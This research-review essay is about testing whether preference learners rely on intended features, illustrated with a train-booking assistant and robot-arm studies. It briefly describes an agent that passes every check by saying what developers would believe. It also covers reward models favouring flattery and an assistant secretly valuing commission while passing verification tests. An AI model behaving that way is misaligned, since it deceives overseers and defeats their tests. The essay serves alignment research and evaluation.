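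Between these extremes, how much particularism matters depends on how often features change direction. Particularists claim that features can do this, which does not mean that they often do, and Dancy allows that some features count a certain way by default. If directness and price settle 95% of a traveller's bookings, the assistant can use them and treat the friend in the town as an exception. Relying on a short list of features would be riskier for moral decisions in unfamiliar situations, where nobody knows how common such reversals are.

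### What people leave out because it is obvious

When people list what matters to them, they think of the choices they expect to face. A traveller who says "directness and price" probably also cares about not leaving at three in the morning, but has never had to turn down such a train. If the assistant assumes the list fully determines the traveller's preferences, it will book the 3 a.m. train whenever that train is direct and cheap.

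Peng and colleagues' method learns from the features people don't mention. In their main task, a person compares two mushrooms with six features each and names the features that mattered. The method assumes the other features were irrelevant and creates new examples by swapping their values between the two mushrooms while keeping the preference the same. If the person names two features, the other four can be swapped in up to 15 ways, so one answer becomes as many as 16 examples. The learned rewards became accurate after fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered.

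Peng and colleagues distinguish two versions of the assumption. The unnamed features could be irrelevant in general, in which case the method may give them any values, or irrelevant only in this context, for the values the person saw. They chose the second as the more cautious. That was wise, because not mentioning a feature is evidence of indifference only if the options differed in that feature. Suppose the traveller compares two trips that both leave at nine and names only price. Under the second version, swapping the departure times changes nothing, so the assistant learns nothing about them. Under the first, it would conclude that the traveller is equally happy to take the 3 a.m. train.

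The mask in Hwang and colleagues' mug experiments is closer to the first version. For "stay away from the laptop", it marks the orientation of the robot's hand, and therefore the tilt of the mug, as irrelevant. This was correct for the simulated people, who had no preference about anything their instructions left out. But someone with a full cup of coffee would want the robot to keep it upright and might not think to say so. The demonstrations could correct the mask, since people normally carry coffee upright, but the masking loss pushes the learner to ignore orientation.

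People can also neglect a feature they care about while teaching, because they cannot attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this by sorting a robot's features into three groups, using the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, and goes back to being uncertain about the neglected ones. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, choosing the pairs that would reduce its uncertainty most. These pairs differ mainly in the neglected features.

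In simulations, this prior improved the results by 13% on average after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept the misleading lessons from the demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, using this prior helped, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. But if people attend only to that feature, their answers do not show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results with such instructions improved at first and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature. The method also depends on the features being sorted correctly, and in the study with people, the researchers supplied the correct sorting. If the robot wrongly classes the tilt of the mug as "irrelevant", it will hardly ever ask about it.

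These studies provide only limited evidence that people can name the factors behind their own decisions. Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should achieve, and Peng and colleagues gave their 36 participants the reward functions to apply, so both groups could read off which features mattered. Only Basu and colleagues' ten students answered from their own preferences, and they chose from seven features the researchers had listed. None of the studies asked people to state the defaults they would normally leave unsaid. A traveller might never think to mention three in the morning, but would object as soon as the assistant suggested it. This is a reason to test a learner on unusual cases before relying on anyone's list.

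## Checking whether a learner relies on the right features

Testing a learner on unusual cases, such as the 3 a.m. train, can expose three faults. The assistant may have no feature for what the traveller cares about, as with the client who is afraid of tunnels. It may consider the right feature but lack evidence that distinguishes that feature from another. Or it may follow a proxy even though its training supplied such evidence. Each fault needs its own check, because an assistant can have one without the others.

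### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

In the Boltzmann model, β measures how reliably a person picks the better option, and modellers usually fix it in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot estimates β together with the person's goal. If a demonstration is close to the best movement under some hypothesis about what the person wants, the robot infers a high β for that hypothesis. If the demonstration looks poor under every hypothesis, the robot infers a low β for all of them, which suggests that the hypothesis space lacks whatever the person cares about.

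Suppose an assistant considers only two hypotheses, that a client wants direct trains or that the client wants cheap ones, when the client is really avoiding tunnels. The client chooses ten times between an expensive direct train and a cheap one with a change, and takes the direct train six times. If the assistant assumes that people follow their preference 90% of the time, the odds in favour of "direct" are 81 to 1. If it estimates reliability instead, the best fit is a client who wants direct trains and picks them 60% of the time, which gives a β of about 0.4, compared with 2.2 for 90% reliability. The assistant should then stop and check what its two hypotheses leave out.

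Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot could represent efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right hypothesis for ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every hypothesis.

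In another study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When they tried to turn the cup upright and the robot had no feature for the cup's angle, a robot that estimated β ended up closer to the intended movement than one with a fixed β. It mostly avoided learning something false about the table, though it did not learn to keep the cup upright. When the robot had the relevant feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

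This is a version of Utgoff and Mitchell's test that tolerates mistakes, and it also fails to catch a wrong hypothesis that happens to fit the demonstration. When the arm started from a different position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup far from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. A larger hypothesis space makes this error more likely because it contains more wrong hypotheses that might fit.

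Low confidence can also have other causes. A client who books at random would produce it. So did people asked to keep the cup close to the table, because they lowered it gradually. The ideal movement by the robot's measure was straight down. A designer can therefore use the check to detect that something is wrong with the model of the person, but must ask further questions to find out what it is.

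### Choosing questions that separate the rivals

Suppose the hypothesis space is adequate, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that the traveller cares only about directness or only about leaving in the morning. Every trip so far has been both direct and in the morning. Tadepalli and Russell's membership queries showed how much a learner can gain by choosing its own cases, and here the assistant can calculate which question is worth asking. The expected information from a question is

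H(answer) − Σ P(h) H(answer | h)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the hypotheses h. One bit is the amount needed to settle a fifty-fifty question completely. If the traveller picks the preferred option 90% of the time and all the trips cost the same, three possible questions compare as follows:

| Choice offered | Picks the first if directness matters | Picks the first if morning matters | Expected information |
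|---|---|---|---|
| Direct morning trip, or evening trip with a change | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Direct morning trip, or direct evening trip | 50% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Direct evening trip, or morning trip with a change | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The first question resembles the traveller's past bookings, so the assistant could ask it repeatedly without learning which feature matters. The last question presents a distinguishing situation. If the traveller picks the direct evening trip, the probability that directness matters rises from 50% to 90%, and a second such answer raises it to about 99%. Merker and colleagues' robot chose its questions on the same principle.

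The calculation covers only the hypotheses the assistant has thought of. A traveller who wants trips that are both direct and in the morning would dislike both options in the last question, so the assistant should also allow the answer "neither". If the direct line runs along the coast while the other goes through the mountains, the client who is afraid of tunnels will pick the direct trip, and the assistant will draw the wrong conclusion. It can reduce this risk by asking about several pairs of trains that differ in other ways.

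A learner also needs a reliable way to measure how well its data already distinguish between rival explanations of people's preferences. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compare a language model's answers before and after training to infer the reward function it was trained on. They begin with a broad probability distribution over the reward's weights, update it in five rounds, and treat its shrinking volume as evidence of falling ambiguity. In one test, they used the inferred reward to train a new model to be less toxic. Training with the first round's reward led to repetitive, broken text, but rewards from later rounds worked about as well as the true one.

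However, the volume can shrink even when the data do not separate two features. Bou and colleagues use an approximation that gives each weight its own mean and variance and ignores correlations between weights. Bookings from the traveller's old route, for example, show how much the traveller values directness and low price together, but not how much of that value belongs to each. The approximation's variance for each weight would still keep shrinking. A better test of whether the data separate directness from price is the uncertainty about the difference between their weights. A simpler one is to check whether the data include any expensive direct trains.

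### A driving test for values

A trained system may follow the wrong feature even if its training data separated the candidates, so someone has to test the system itself. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, in which a few questions should show whether a robot's values are acceptable. They assume that the person's reward function and the robot's are both weighted sums of the same features. The robot counts as aligned if every policy that is best by its own reward is also best by the person's. It is enough that, wherever the person prefers action a to action b,

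w′ · (Φ_a − Φ_b) > 0

where w′ is the list of the robot's weights and Φ_a is the total of each feature that follows from action a, with later amounts discounted. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the tester can leave them out.

Suppose directness is worth 3 points to the traveller and every £10 saved is worth 1 point. On the available routes, the direct train costs £10, £20 or £40 more than the train with a change. If the assistant gives weight d to directness and p to each £10 saved, it books correctly on every route if d > p, d > 2p and d < 4p. The last two conditions imply the first, so it is enough to check that the assistant would book the direct train for £20 more but not for £40 more.

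An assistant with d = 2.5 and p = 1 passes, although its weight for directness is wrong. Checking whether a reward is good enough is therefore easier than learning it exactly. But this assistant will book the wrong train on a new route where the direct train costs £28 more.

In a simulated island world, Brown and colleagues needed only two comparisons to verify any robot that met their assumptions. In a driving simulation, they first had to learn the reward from a simulated person's answers to 100 questions, and one test using six of those questions was perfectly accurate. A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot study was right 72% of the time. They also prove that two environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and true reward, if the tester can design the two environments and see everything the robot would do in them.

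That last result depends heavily on the assumption that the robot always acts optimally for a single reward function. The maze agent that was drawn to cheese on the other side of a wall did not act this way, and neither would an assistant that looks for low fares on one website and direct trains on another. The driving test depends just as heavily on the assumption of shared features. An assistant that also values sales commission would pass both questions above if the trains in them paid the same commission.

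If the tester can only observe actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts partly at random may choose well during the test and badly afterwards.

### Making training search for distinguishing situations

A test like this comes after training, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, build the search for distinguishing situations into training. Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of situations. Suppose an assistant earns one point for each direct booking, and the direct train is the cheapest on all but one route in a thousand. An assistant that always books the cheapest train averages 0.999 points per booking, so training that stops within 0.1% of the best possible score may stop with this assistant.

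Their alternative uses regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward in a given situation:

G(π; s) = max V(π′; s) − V(π; s)

where V(π; s) is the expected reward of policy π in situation s and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The assistant that books the cheapest train has a regret of 1 on the unusual route and 0 everywhere else. An adversary that chooses situations to maximize regret will therefore keep presenting that route until the assistant changes.

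Minimizing regret works better here than maximizing the worst-case reward. On a route with no direct trains, every assistant gets zero reward, so an adversary looking for low rewards could keep choosing that route. Regret there is zero because no other policy would have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results that correspond to this example. If situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy are rarer in training than the margin of error that training allows, maximizing average reward can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. But any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible reward on every mixture of those situations. This follows because an agent that can see which situation it is in could have zero regret in all of them. Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 concerned training in which the two goals never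 differed, whereas here they occasionally differ, and minimizing the largest regret makes performance in those situations matter even though they are rare.

They tested the idea in three kinds of maze modelled on Langosco and colleagues' games. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing mazes had to be before standard training produced the intended goal:

| Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing mazes needed |
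|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish that usually holds it | 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

Regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing mazes. One method, PLR⊥, stores the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and trains on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those mazes. In the first task, all the regret-based versions learned the intended goal when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. ACCEL did so in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%, but only when it was given the exact best possible score for each maze.

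Designers rarely have that knowledge, so the practical version estimates the best possible score from the highest score the agent has achieved in the maze. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. The distinguishing mazes had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high score there by chance, and the estimate understated its regret.

The method also depends on training being able to reach the distinguishing situations. When the original mixture had none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The method has an advantage over writing test questions by hand because designers don't have to know the proxy in advance, but their simulator must be able to produce an expensive direct train.

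The rewards in those situations must also be correct, which is a serious limitation when they come from a person's judgement. In Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer who checks code, an agent that copies the engineer's mistakes has zero regret when regret is calculated from the engineer's scores, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not favor the cases where the engineer is wrong.

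### Changing one feature at a time

Reward models allow a more direct check, because a tester can edit an answer and see how its score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer, such as its length, its jargon or its agreement with the user. They then had the model turn the result back into a plain version, so that both versions were rewrites. People compared 100 of these pairs for each of five features.

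The tested reward models and language models disagreed with the majority of people in about 39% of comparisons. Language models used as judges chose the more flattering answer around 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models also strongly favoured answers formatted as lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on that feature only about 15% of the time. A large effect on the score therefore does not show that a feature is a proxy. The tester also needs to know what people would choose when only that feature changes.

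*RewardExplainer* (2026) makes this kind of test stricter by adding a suspected feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The evidence is strongest if both scores move as predicted.

Training a system not to rely on one proxy can push it towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, the same training caused neither problem. Similarly, an assistant that loses points for choosing low fares might start choosing off-peak trains, which are usually cheap.

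Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The difference appears in the answers the system gives after training on the corrected reward, so they recommend testing those answers and tracking several features at once. They reviewed 30 published fixes and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

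### Recovering a model's prior

The checks so far look at what a learner does with evidence. One could also try to measure what it expected beforehand, to predict which generalizations it will favour. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, the influence of the starting age fades and the distribution of answers approaches the model's prior.

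The most common values in GPT-4's priors matched those in people's priors for lifespans, cake baking times and other everyday quantities. People tend to overestimate how long Pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's prior was more accurate than theirs. For coins, the method produced a U-shaped prior, as if most coins landed almost always on heads or almost always on tails.

A similar result for travellers would be very useful. If a model were given the number of direct trips a traveller had accepted out of ten, a U-shaped prior would assign higher probability to travellers accepting nearly all direct trips or nearly none than to anything in between. This overhypothesis lets an assistant generalize from one booking.

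But *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model without that belief could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it has seen, so that after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips are drawn at random at that rate, so the proportion drifts from round to round until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. The distribution of proportions therefore becomes U-shaped whatever the model believes about coins.

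Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different values. A real prior should come out the same whatever the starting value, whereas the drifting proportion ends at 100% more often if it starts higher. GPT-4o mini failed this check for coins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, and its prior was centred on fair coins. All the models they tested passed the check for lifespans. These models are old now, but the check is just as necessary for newer ones.

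Even a prior that passes may not be the one a model uses in practice. *AutoElicit* (2024) treats this as a separate question and infers, from a model's predictions, the prior that would explain them. The iterated method is also slow because the chains may need many steps to settle, as *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) notes of a related procedure. A prior about what travellers want is still only a prediction, and does not show which feature an assistant will pursue when it books a trip.

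### What a passed test rules out

When a learner passes a test, the result is evidence against explanations of its behavior that predicted it would fail. If the assistant books the expensive direct train, it is not simply looking for low fares, at least in situations like the test. The result is not evidence against an explanation nobody considered, such as a preference for trains that pay commission, unless that explanation also predicted a different booking.

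One view is that this is not enough. Some rival rules always remain untested, as in the example of the 256 rules, and adding features multiplies them. Automated searches for proxies have the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for superficial features that predict which answers people prefer, and in one part of a benchmark it found none among 95 candidates. This result does not show whether no such feature existed or *UNMASK*'s vocabulary could not express one.

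Friedl and colleagues give this view its strongest theoretical support by proving that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. If the developers have no measurements of sunshine, they cannot check its answers about sunshine, so an agent that says whatever they would believe may pass every test they can check.

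The opposing view is that a well-chosen finite set of tests is enough. Two questions were enough in the driving-test example because the tester knew which features the assistant could care about, which fares it would meet, and that it would apply the same weights everywhere. Friedl and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this because, like their Lemma 1, it rules out only a guarantee. Developers who know which proxies their kind of network tends to learn can test for those first.

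Random tests require less background knowledge, but they support a weaker conclusion. If an assistant makes no mistakes on 299 random trips, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of trips from the same source, whatever features it uses. But if expensive direct trains appear on only one route in a thousand, there is about a 74% chance that the 299 trips include none of them. Someone who suspects that the assistant chooses by price can test this with a single trip that includes such a train.

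For a booking assistant, a combination of the two is probably enough. Travellers can name most of the features that matter, and mistakes do little harm and get noticed by the traveller. The case for relying on it is much weaker when a system will act in situations that its testers cannot list, or whose answers they cannot judge. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the testers don't know enough to choose them or judge the results.
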